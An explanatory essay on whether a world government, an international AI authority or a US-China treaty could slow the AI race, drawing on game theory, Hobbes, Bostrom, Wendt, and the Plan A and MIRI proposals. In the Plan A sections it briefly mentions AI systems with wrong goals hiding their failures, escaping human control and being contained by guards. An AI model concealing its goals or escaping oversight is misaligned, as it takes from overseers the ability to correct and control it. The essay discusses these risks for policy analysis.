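# Would global governance or a world government slow the AI race between the United States and China, and could either be achieved?

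## What an AI race is, and what forms a global authority could take

The United States and China are the leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the debate about the dangers of AI concerns the competition between them. Neither government can impose rules on the other. If Washington made its companies spend an extra year on safety testing, Beijing would not have to do the same, and the reverse is also true. Each therefore has some reason to fear that caution will leave it behind. The question is whether an authority above the two states would remove that fear and so slow the race, whether something weaker would be enough, and whether either could be achieved.

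How much it matters to come second depends on what the winner gains. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain. (Since September 2026 the White House has used the word for AI in general, as Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, so an American official who speaks of superintelligence may just mean AI.) Some strategists expect the first state that builds superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the case for racing, argues that this would require a leap in military power too sudden for rivals to match or interrupt, and that the leap would also have to defeat their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI improves gradually, rivals can stay roughly level, and coming second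 matters much less. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could easily overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. They themselves think the effects are very hard to predict.

Race dynamics arise when each developer moves faster or takes less care because it fears a rival will get there first. American politics offers examples of both. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a competent person. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians of both parties came to accept that regulation must not hamper the country's ability to outcompete China.

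A country need only believe its rival is racing to behave this way. Whether China is racing towards superintelligence is disputed, and Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on doing so. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. An arrangement that eases the race between governments would not necessarily ease the one among companies.

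When two countries race even though both would rather go slowly, the result is a coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. Many scholars of international relations trace such failures to anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. Anarchy in this sense does not imply disorder, since states without a common ruler still follow many common rules. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued for a strong sovereign, thought leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. But no higher authority can hold a member to the league once it decides to leave.

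Anarchy also creates the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. An exchange in September 2026 illustrates this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them. Chips are the core of compute, which also includes the data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI. An American company that is thinking of slowing down would be reassured if its rival were short of compute. Beijing saw the request as an attempt to hold China back, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the hostile response. AI probably makes the dilemma worse, because outsiders cannot count it as they count planes or missiles, a difficulty that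 Rendall and colleagues stress. Each side therefore has to guess at the other's strength, and a nervous government has reason to make a high estimate.

### Two pictures of the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. In both, each country either restrains itself or races. The numbers rank the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first in each cell. They show the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than the next.

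| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If China holds back, the United States gets its best outcome by racing. If China races, the United States avoids its worst outcome by racing too. The same is true for China, so both race and get their second-worst outcome. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives nuclear weapons as the classic case. Suppose a state loses 1 by building them but can take 2 from its rival if it alone has them. If one state builds, it gains 1 overall and its rival loses 2. If both build, they end up in a standoff and each loses 1. If neither builds, neither loses anything, but each is tempted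 to build because it would gain by being the only one armed.

| Assurance game | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. If both hold back or both race, neither side gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It is also called the stag hunt, after hunters who can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race.

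The tables differ only in that the 3 and the 4 are swapped, so which one applies depends on whether a state would rather win alone or have nobody race. Katzke and Futerman think a rational state would prefer that nobody race, since a race to superintelligence could start a war, produce a system that its makers cannot control, or give a few people at home enough power to end democracy. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries and concludes that they would sabotage each other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that either table could apply, depending largely on how much harm states believe a loss of control would do.

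The difference matters because the two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, proof that China is holding back does not help, because the United States does best by racing while China holds back. Mutual restraint then requires enforcement, with a penalty large enough to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. The penalty need not come from a higher authority. If the game goes on for years, the threat that the other side will resume racing may be enough. But that threat fails against a breakout, a secret or sudden breach of an agreement to gain a lead, if the lead becomes decisive before the rival can react. The time the rival has to react is the response window.

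An assurance game mainly needs trust, and verification, which lets each party check that the others are keeping an agreement, can supply much of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the checks could be far from perfect. They illustrate the game with a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. If their table is read to fit their description of the game, a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff if a state puts the chance of its rival's restraint above one in nine. But that threshold depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to join the race. If the state left behind gets minus 90 instead of 0, which is reasonable if the loser is at the winner's mercy, the chance has to exceed about 92 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is itself close to ruin, which would lower the figure.

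People close to the race state preferences that fit an assurance game. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. This is weak evidence that the race is an assurance game, because a party that secretly hoped to race alone would have reason to say the same thing.

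### From hotlines to a world state

Between a telephone line and a world government lie many arrangements, and they differ chiefly in what they can make a state do.

| Form of authority | What it can compel |
|---|---|
| Dialogue and hotlines | Nothing; the two sides exchange information and warnings. |
| Shared standards | Nothing by law; a state that ignores them may lose reputation or partners. |
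| Treaty with inspections | Its members must keep agreed limits and admit inspectors, but other states have to punish any breach. |
| International agency that licenses or inspects | Laboratories and data centres must get its permission or open their doors, with national governments supplying the force. |
| Joint monopoly on the most dangerous work | Members must close their own projects of that kind and leave the work to a shared one. |
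| Federal world state | All states must obey its laws on common matters such as arms, and govern the rest themselves. |
| Unitary world state | Everyone must obey it on any matter it chooses to take up. |

The weaker forms of global authority require little of governments. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can gain from cooperation on AI safety without trusting China or slowing its own development. This cooperation would be meant to make the race safer without slowing it. Weaker forms may also prepare the way for stronger ones. For example, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines and get verification ready. A treaty would require more. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds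 It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a treaty against superintelligence would need real monitoring and enforcement even if most leaders sincerely believed in it, because a few might be reckless.

Global governance means rules and bodies through which states act together while each stays sovereign, and it covers everything in the table down to the joint monopoly. World government, which begins with the federal world state, is a single authority that can make and enforce laws over all states and that they cannot lawfully leave. Other writers define the terms differently. The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes global governance as "collective organization and regulation without coercion", which would exclude a treaty with serious penalties. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, holds that a world government requires compulsory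 settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature that can enforce its laws, and some central leadership. A body with binding power over every state on AI alone would be a narrow world government under the first, broader definition, but not under Falk's.

The joint monopoly is the least stable of these forms. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how a shared project might become a world government in practice without anyone having voted for it. The project's governing board would decide which instructions its AGI follows. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the board would control the most powerful systems in existence.

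The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined a wider term, "singleton", for outcomes of this sort. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one highest-level decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. This could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A world government too weak to put down a rebellious member would not qualify. Because a single state with a decisive advantage would be a singleton, the race might produce the kind of supreme authority that some people propose as a remedy for it.

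A stronger form of global authority has more legal power, but that does not guarantee more obedience. Immanuel Kant considered a world republic an ideal, but he feared that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would pass from despotism into anarchy.

### Effect and tractability

People often confuse two questions about such authorities. The first is effect, or whether an authority would reduce the race if it existed. The second is tractability, or how much progress towards creating it a given effort can be expected to produce. Jean-Jacques Rousseau separated them in 1756, when he commented on the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a federation of European princes, with a congress to settle their disputes and joint war against any member that defied it. Rousseau had no doubts about the effect, and wrote that if the federation existed for a single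 day, experience would make it last for ever. But he thought the princes would never agree to it, so only a revolution could establish it, and the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

His worry about the revolution shows that the process of creating an authority has effects of its own. Bostrom likewise warns of the harm if one nation tried to create a singleton by force while others could still resist. Whether an authority would slow the race also depends on how soon it could be achieved, since one that takes fifty years to build cannot slow a race that ends in ten.

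The claim that coordination would be hard to achieve needs evidence. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace asks what makes it so hard, given that four of the people supposedly caught in the arms race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Whether a global authority is desirable is a separate question, since one could be achievable, stop the race, and still be worse than the race.

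There are four positions in the debate. Supporters of a world authority think only a power above both states can end the race, and Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, argues more generally that such a government may be more plausible and desirable than people think. Supporters of a limited agreement, including Katzke and Futerman, think verified limits on the most dangerous work would let both countries hold back while each stays sovereign. Those who would compete or deter instead rely on strength. Anthropic, for example, argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in compute. Opponents of world government think it would be more dangerous than the race. Their concerns include two raised in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, that it could turn totalitarian and that its subjects would have nowhere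 else to go.

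## The case that only a world authority can end the race

Supporters of a world authority doubt that rival states can rely on each other's promises when no higher power can enforce them. Hobbes made the classic form of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), where he asked how people would live without government.

### Hobbes and the need for a common power

Hobbes starts from the fact that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help from others. So nobody is safe, and the most reasonable way to protect oneself is to overpower others before they attack. Even people who would be content with what they have must do this, because those who only defend themselves do not last long. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days when nobody fights, because everyone knows fighting may start at any time.

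In Hobbes's view, an agreement to stop would benefit everyone, but a person who disarmed alone would "expose himself to prey". Promises do not solve the problem, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". He thought people keep their word because they fear the consequences of breaking it, and that they will live in peace only under a "common power to keep them all in awe".

Applied to the AI race, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

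1. The United States and China would both be better off if both held back the most dangerous AI than if both raced.
2. Neither can safely hold back unless it can count on the other to do the same.
3. A state can count on a rival's promise only if the rival would lose more by breaking it than it would gain.
4. When the gain may be a decisive advantage, only a power stronger than both states could make a breach cost more than it brings in.
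5. No such power exists today.
6. Therefore promises between the two states cannot end the race, and only a common power could.

The argument is strongest if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because in an assurance game neither state would want to break its promise as long as the other kept its own.

The comparison between persons and states is weakest at premise 4, which rules out the two states punishing each other. Hobbes did not call for a government over governments. He wrote that kings stand towards one another in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other. But he thought this caused less misery than a war among individuals, because the kings still protect their subjects' industry.

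States have also been harder to destroy than people, though nuclear weapons may have changed that. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) describes the later debate on this point. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that nuclear missiles, which can destroy a state in one blow, have made states as vulnerable as individuals and given them the same reason to accept a common power. The philosopher Gregory Kavka objects that a state that attacks a nuclear power can expect to be destroyed in return, a protection that individuals without a government lack. States may therefore prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

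Superintelligence would remove Kavka's objection if it let one state disarm the other before the other could retaliate. Otherwise, each side could still punish the other for a breach and would have less need of a third power to do so. The Hobbesian case should therefore persuade people who expect one state to gain a decisive advantage much more than people who expect AI to improve gradually.

It is also unclear how a world authority could be created. Kavka noticed that Hobbes gave people reasons to obey an existing government but did not show how people who distrust one another could create one. Wendt adds that the soldiers and police of a new common power would need protection from each other, with no higher power to provide it. Washington and Beijing would face the same difficulty. An authority able to restrain both would need more force than either has, and much of that force would have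 to come from them. If they trusted each other enough to hand it over, they might not need the authority.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom argues that a supreme world authority, which he calls a singleton, could solve problems that may defeat a world of many independent powers. One is the arms race. Another is the danger that a single state or group will reach superintelligence first and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else. Bostrom thinks a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. It could take different forms, even a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that everyone else eventually finds it worthwhile to join. He considers it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and says it could be good, bad or neutral.

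Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more general argument for strong global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. No ball can be put back, since "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, no government could have kept the secret for long, and a few people in every large population would have used one.

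The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

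- States cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

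Bostrom then distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate a world in this condition.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something ruinous. | A nuclear first strike leaves the attacker almost unharmed. |
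| Type-2b | Very many actors each do a little damage because it pays them to. | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated users would go ahead with it. | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter. |

Bostrom writes that a race to superintelligence could be a Type-2a vulnerability, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He describes a similar choice in an imaginary Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculate a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. They would want all of humanity to wait, but they might test the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait.

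Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing and effective global governance. He thinks halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours delaying especially dangerous technologies. Policing does little for a Type-2a vulnerability, since a government with perfect control of its own territory can still choose to race. With effective global governance, "the solution becomes trivial", because a body with enough power can forbid every state to use the technology destructively. For nuclear weapons, it could order states to dismantle them and send inspectors, or keep its own arsenal as a safeguard against breakout.

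If dangerous AI became cheap enough for small groups to build, the world would also face a Type-1 vulnerability, and an authority over states would not be enough. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. At about 140 dollars per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could misuse such a system.

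Governments might prefer to wait until a danger is obvious before they give up any sovereignty. Bostrom thinks this is risky because international agreements can take decades and the danger may leave much less time. His main evidence is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat and still disarmed only partially. Their arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have any, which Bostrom himself credits partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation. Scholars disagree about how much of this was luck. The Cold War is therefore good evidence that states without a common ruler fail to remove a shared danger, but weaker evidence that they cannot contain one.

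Bostrom also says a solution may be possible without any authority. A Type-2a vulnerability involves only a few actors, so changing the attitudes of a few governments could make a large difference. A world in which striking first is safe would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Bostrom does not endorse a world government. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not. If the hypothesis has some chance of being true, that is a reason to strengthen global governance, and a higher chance makes the reason stronger. He declines to judge whether this reason outweighs those against, such as the danger that a pernicious ideology could permanently capture a world government. The authority he has in mind would need power only over problems that threaten devastation.

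Under the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a single superpower could take the place of a shared authority if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else. An American official who wants to win the AI race could accept every step of that argument and conclude that the United States should become that superpower.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

Wendt argues that states will come under a shared authority whether or not anyone plans it, and guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) described him as perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations and cited his claim as a sign that scholars were taking world government seriously again.

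Wendt follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. A world state would therefore require that countries stop seeing each other as military threats, that all of them defend any victim of attack, and that a common authority make binding decisions about the use of force. Countries could keep their own armies and run their own economies and cultures. He thinks a fully developed European Union would be a world state if it covered the globe.

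Two forces push in this direction. One is military competition, which makes weapons more destructive and war less bearable. Wendt accepts Kavka's point that fear of destruction will not produce a world state by itself, since states can settle for deterrence. He adds a second force, the struggle for recognition, which he takes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People and groups want others to accept them as having rights and standing, and will sometimes die for it. Conquest cannot fully satisfy even the conqueror's desire for recognition, because recognition is worth little when it comes from someone he despises and has forced to give it. When two groups recognise each other as equals, they also start to form a common identity. Wendt concludes that any order that denies some people equal recognition is unstable in the long run. He describes five stages on the way to a world state.

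| Stage | What states grant each other | Why it does or does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No rights at all | Conquered peoples revolt, and equal rivals wear each other out. |
| Society of states | Sovereignty, though limited war remains legitimate | War becomes costlier and citizens less willing to die in it. |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has a duty to help the victim of an aggressor. |
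| Collective security | Defence of any member under attack | A member can still leave, rearm and withdraw its recognition. |
| World state | Equal standing that a common authority enforces | Wendt expects it to last, because it satisfies the desire for recognition. |

The world may skip stages or slip back for a time. As evidence of the general trend, Wendt cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But this decline does not show that the number will reach one, and the number has risen since 1945 as colonies became independent. Wendt counts this rise in his favour too, because peoples must gain recognition before they can join a larger whole as equals, but a theory is hard to test if both mergers and break-ups support it. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to the claim that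 the outcome is inevitable, because very little except death lies beyond the power of human free will.

The great powers have the most to lose from a world state. Wendt expects them to join eventually because smaller states and groups will acquire more destructive weapons, making life outside a common legal order more dangerous even for the strong. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) conceded that nobody can force the United States to join, but he hoped that Americans would find it hypocritical to stay out. His moral argument was that supporters of democracy believe power should answer to the people it affects, yet each state claims the right to decide alone when its security requires killing foreigners. The same principle could apply to an AI race that endangers people in countries with no say in it.

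Wendt has several replies to the fear that a world state would be despotic. An empire that denied its subjects equal standing would be unstable because they would keep struggling for recognition. States would join gradually and by consent, as they did in the European Union, and would insist on checks and balances. India shows that a democracy can govern more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages. He also argues that the present system is itself a kind of despotism, because states can kill foreigners without being accountable to them.

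His reply about stability is less convincing if AI becomes very powerful. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. The subjects of such a state might still want recognition but have no means of fighting for it.

A world state that takes a century or two to form would also probably come too late to slow the AI race. In its minimal form, Wendt's world state would control violence and leave most other matters to its members. This would remove much of the military reason to race, but countries and companies could still compete for profit and prestige unless the authority also had power over AI.

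### Proposals for an authority over AI

In *Taking control* (2023), written for Britain's AI Safety Summit that year, Miotti and Wasil propose an authority of this narrower kind, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). MAGIC would bring researchers from all member countries into one highly secure institution. It would study how to control advanced AI and be the only project in the world allowed to build it.

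MAGIC would set two limits on the amount of computation used to train an AI system. Only MAGIC could train systems above the higher limit. To train one between the two limits, a company would first have to convince a regulator approved by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the lower limit, companies could carry on as before. Miotti and Wasil suggested setting the higher limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. MAGIC would have to revise this limit as better methods allowed developers to get more from the same computation. Governments would also set up a "kill switch", a procedure for quickly ordering companies and data centres to halt a training run or withdraw a system from use. Regular drills would test it.

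These are strong powers over companies, but MAGIC would depend on national governments to enforce them. Its members would use sanctions and restrictions on advanced chips against countries that refused to join, while those that joined would get access to technical expertise. This might persuade a small country, but the United States or China would be much harder to coerce, so MAGIC would not be the common power that Hobbes had in mind. Instead, it would reduce the race because neither country would have a separate project with which to beat the other, as long as both remained members and kept the rules.

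Miotti and Wasil wanted one leading country to cap its own developers first, and hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit. Three years later, there is no such treaty. A cap at the level they proposed would also be harder to introduce now, because it would stop companies from training replacements for many systems already in use.

A more recent call for international control comes from the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of ten organisations that includes PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. Its name refers to the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. In an appeal from around the start of 2026, the coalition's president, Rufo Guerreschi, argues that even a perfect method for making AI safe would be useless unless every leading laboratory had to adopt it, and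 that a treaty among a hundred countries would be useless without the United States and China. He therefore wants Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to lead the negotiations, and his coalition is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump.

Guerreschi wants a treaty that would reliably prevent superintelligence and grave misuse, and also reduce the concentration of power and wealth. Preventing superintelligence would require a body with power over every laboratory capable of building it, including those in the United States and China. But his appeal does not specify what that body could order or who would enforce its orders. Guerreschi accepts that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than live under a treaty that had turned into an authoritarian dystopia.

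He cites polling in which 77 per cent of American voters supported a strong international treaty on AI, but this does not show that they would accept an authority able to overrule their own government. The prominent supporters he lists do not necessarily favour a world authority either. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for instance, called the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore", which is much weaker than asking for such an authority.

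At its founding, MAGIC would be a form of global governance. Its monopoly over one technology would not necessarily make it a world government, just as a central bank can be the only body allowed to issue banknotes without governing the country. MAGIC would have authority over one activity, its members would join by treaty, and their own officials would enforce its rules. It would lack the monopoly on violence that Wendt requires and the control over matters such as taxation and territory that Bostrom expects of a singleton.

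This could change if MAGIC built superintelligence and became a world government in practice, as Forethought describes. If its members kept it from building anything that powerful, it would have only the force they were willing to lend it, and the United States or China could probably defy it.

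## The case that a limited agreement between the two powers is enough

Supporters of a limited agreement argue that the United States and China might as well deal with each other directly, since an international authority over AI would depend on the two governments to enforce its rules. They accept Hobbes's point that rivals can't rely on promises alone, but they think the two states could deter cheating without a power above them, provided each could monitor the other's data centres and act in time to punish a breach.

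### Why two states might be enough

The argument depends on how few countries can build advanced AI. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies can design the chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. He says they are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That description fits Taiwan badly, since the island is home to TSMC, one of the most important chipmakers, and Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory. Joint control of the chip supply would therefore involve one of the most dangerous disputes between the two powers.

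*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and left everyone else free to continue, it estimates that the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. So even supporters do not think a purely bilateral deal would be enough for long, but they claim that the two powers, once they agreed, could bring in or hold back everyone else.

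### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story, meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the American government makes wise choices, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

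In the story, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the president who takes office in 2029 proposes joint regulation to China. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure. The whole world stops training new models until each power can audit the other's data centres, but companies may keep running their existing models. From the early 2030s, private companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts. Work towards superintelligence restarts in 2040 if researchers have by then solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

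In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said these terms mainly aim to buy time by prohibiting an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each advance speeds up the next. He expects developers to have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence. Some failures would also stay hidden, because a capable AI with the wrong goals could conceal them until it no longer needed to. A lead of a few months in a race would not leave enough time for this work.

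Companies would have to publish how they train their models, including designs, methods and safety techniques, although customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo thinks openness would speed up safety research and make dangerous practices easier to spot. It would also let the public see what values a company is training into its AI. The trained models would stay closed. A secret project that obtained an expert-level model could reach superintelligence very quickly, since that step takes only two months in the story's version without a deal.

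Publication would also help other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. This is meant to prevent a few executives, or one president, from commanding an enormous workforce of AIs that nobody else could match. If research moves at an ordinary pace, the leader cannot use its own AI to pull further ahead while the others learn from its papers.

Waiting is risky because the world would go on building data centres. If the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and move faster than before. The plan therefore calls for both sides to be able to destroy whatever they build under the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) quotes its suggestion that China put its new data centres in Canada and the United States put its own in Mongolia, where each side's data centres would be exposed to attack by the other.

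Plan A delays superintelligence by about ten years, but people living through it would still see faster change than any earlier generation did. In the story, the American economy grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

#### Why the authors would not simply stop

If AI is so dangerous, stopping its development altogether looks safer, and Plan A expresses some sympathy for this option, which it calls Plan S. Plan A's main objection is that treaties end. Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, points to the agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades until the last one expired in 2026. If a halt collapsed after a similar period with alignment still unsolved, the race would begin again, perhaps between more hostile governments.

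Alexander mentions two other limits on how long an agreement could work. The first is the time a secret Chinese military AI project would need to become decisive. The estimate is more than a decade, assuming that China hides about 1.5 per cent of its computing capacity for the project. The second is that training gets cheaper each year. Once a university's computers can produce a dangerous AI, no government can prove that it has none.

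Plan A lets the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but each extra year would give a hidden project more time and make dangerous AI cheaper to train, so the right to extend the pause is worth less than it seems. Plan A would therefore use the pause to set vast numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centres, on the theory that today's safety methods might still roughly work at that level and that guards could contain the AIs if those methods failed.

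Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people who work on alignment with AI help would probably settle on wrong answers. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes him as calling the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Soares also thinks that trying the plan might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.

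Much of this disagreement depends on whether a deal would last and whether building stronger AI early on would add more danger than help. Plan A says people who expect both should prefer Plan S, while those who expect the deal to be fragile and think stronger AI would help safely should prefer Plan A. Nobody has good evidence on whether stronger AI would help safely, since no one has yet used AI to solve alignment for systems smarter than people. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to Russian roulette. He still prefers Plan A because he thinks AIs would more likely than not escape human control under present conditions.

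### The MIRI agreement

Scher and his co-authors, who also work at MIRI, propose that the two powers stop sooner and for longer, possibly for decades. They drafted a full treaty, modelled partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

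The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Miotti and Wasil proposed the same limit, but this agreement would not exempt a body like MAGIC. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could go on using existing models, including those that exceeded the limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, which took about four times as many operations to train. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about half a million dollars in 2025.

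These limits would soon fail without a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years, which is below the lower limit, so anyone could build it undetected. A single discovery can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals almost two years of progress at that rate.

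The treaty would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

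This is the sharpest difference from Plan A, which would forbid only the most dangerous lines of research and publish the rest. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a plan to slow AI progress should restrict open publication, because it has driven most of that progress. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a highly efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it in secret, and the treaty would depend on both being too frightened to try. But publishing the method would spread it even more widely. Both plans are therefore weakest if someone discovers a way to build superintelligence with little compute, though the MIRI ban at least makes that discovery less likely.

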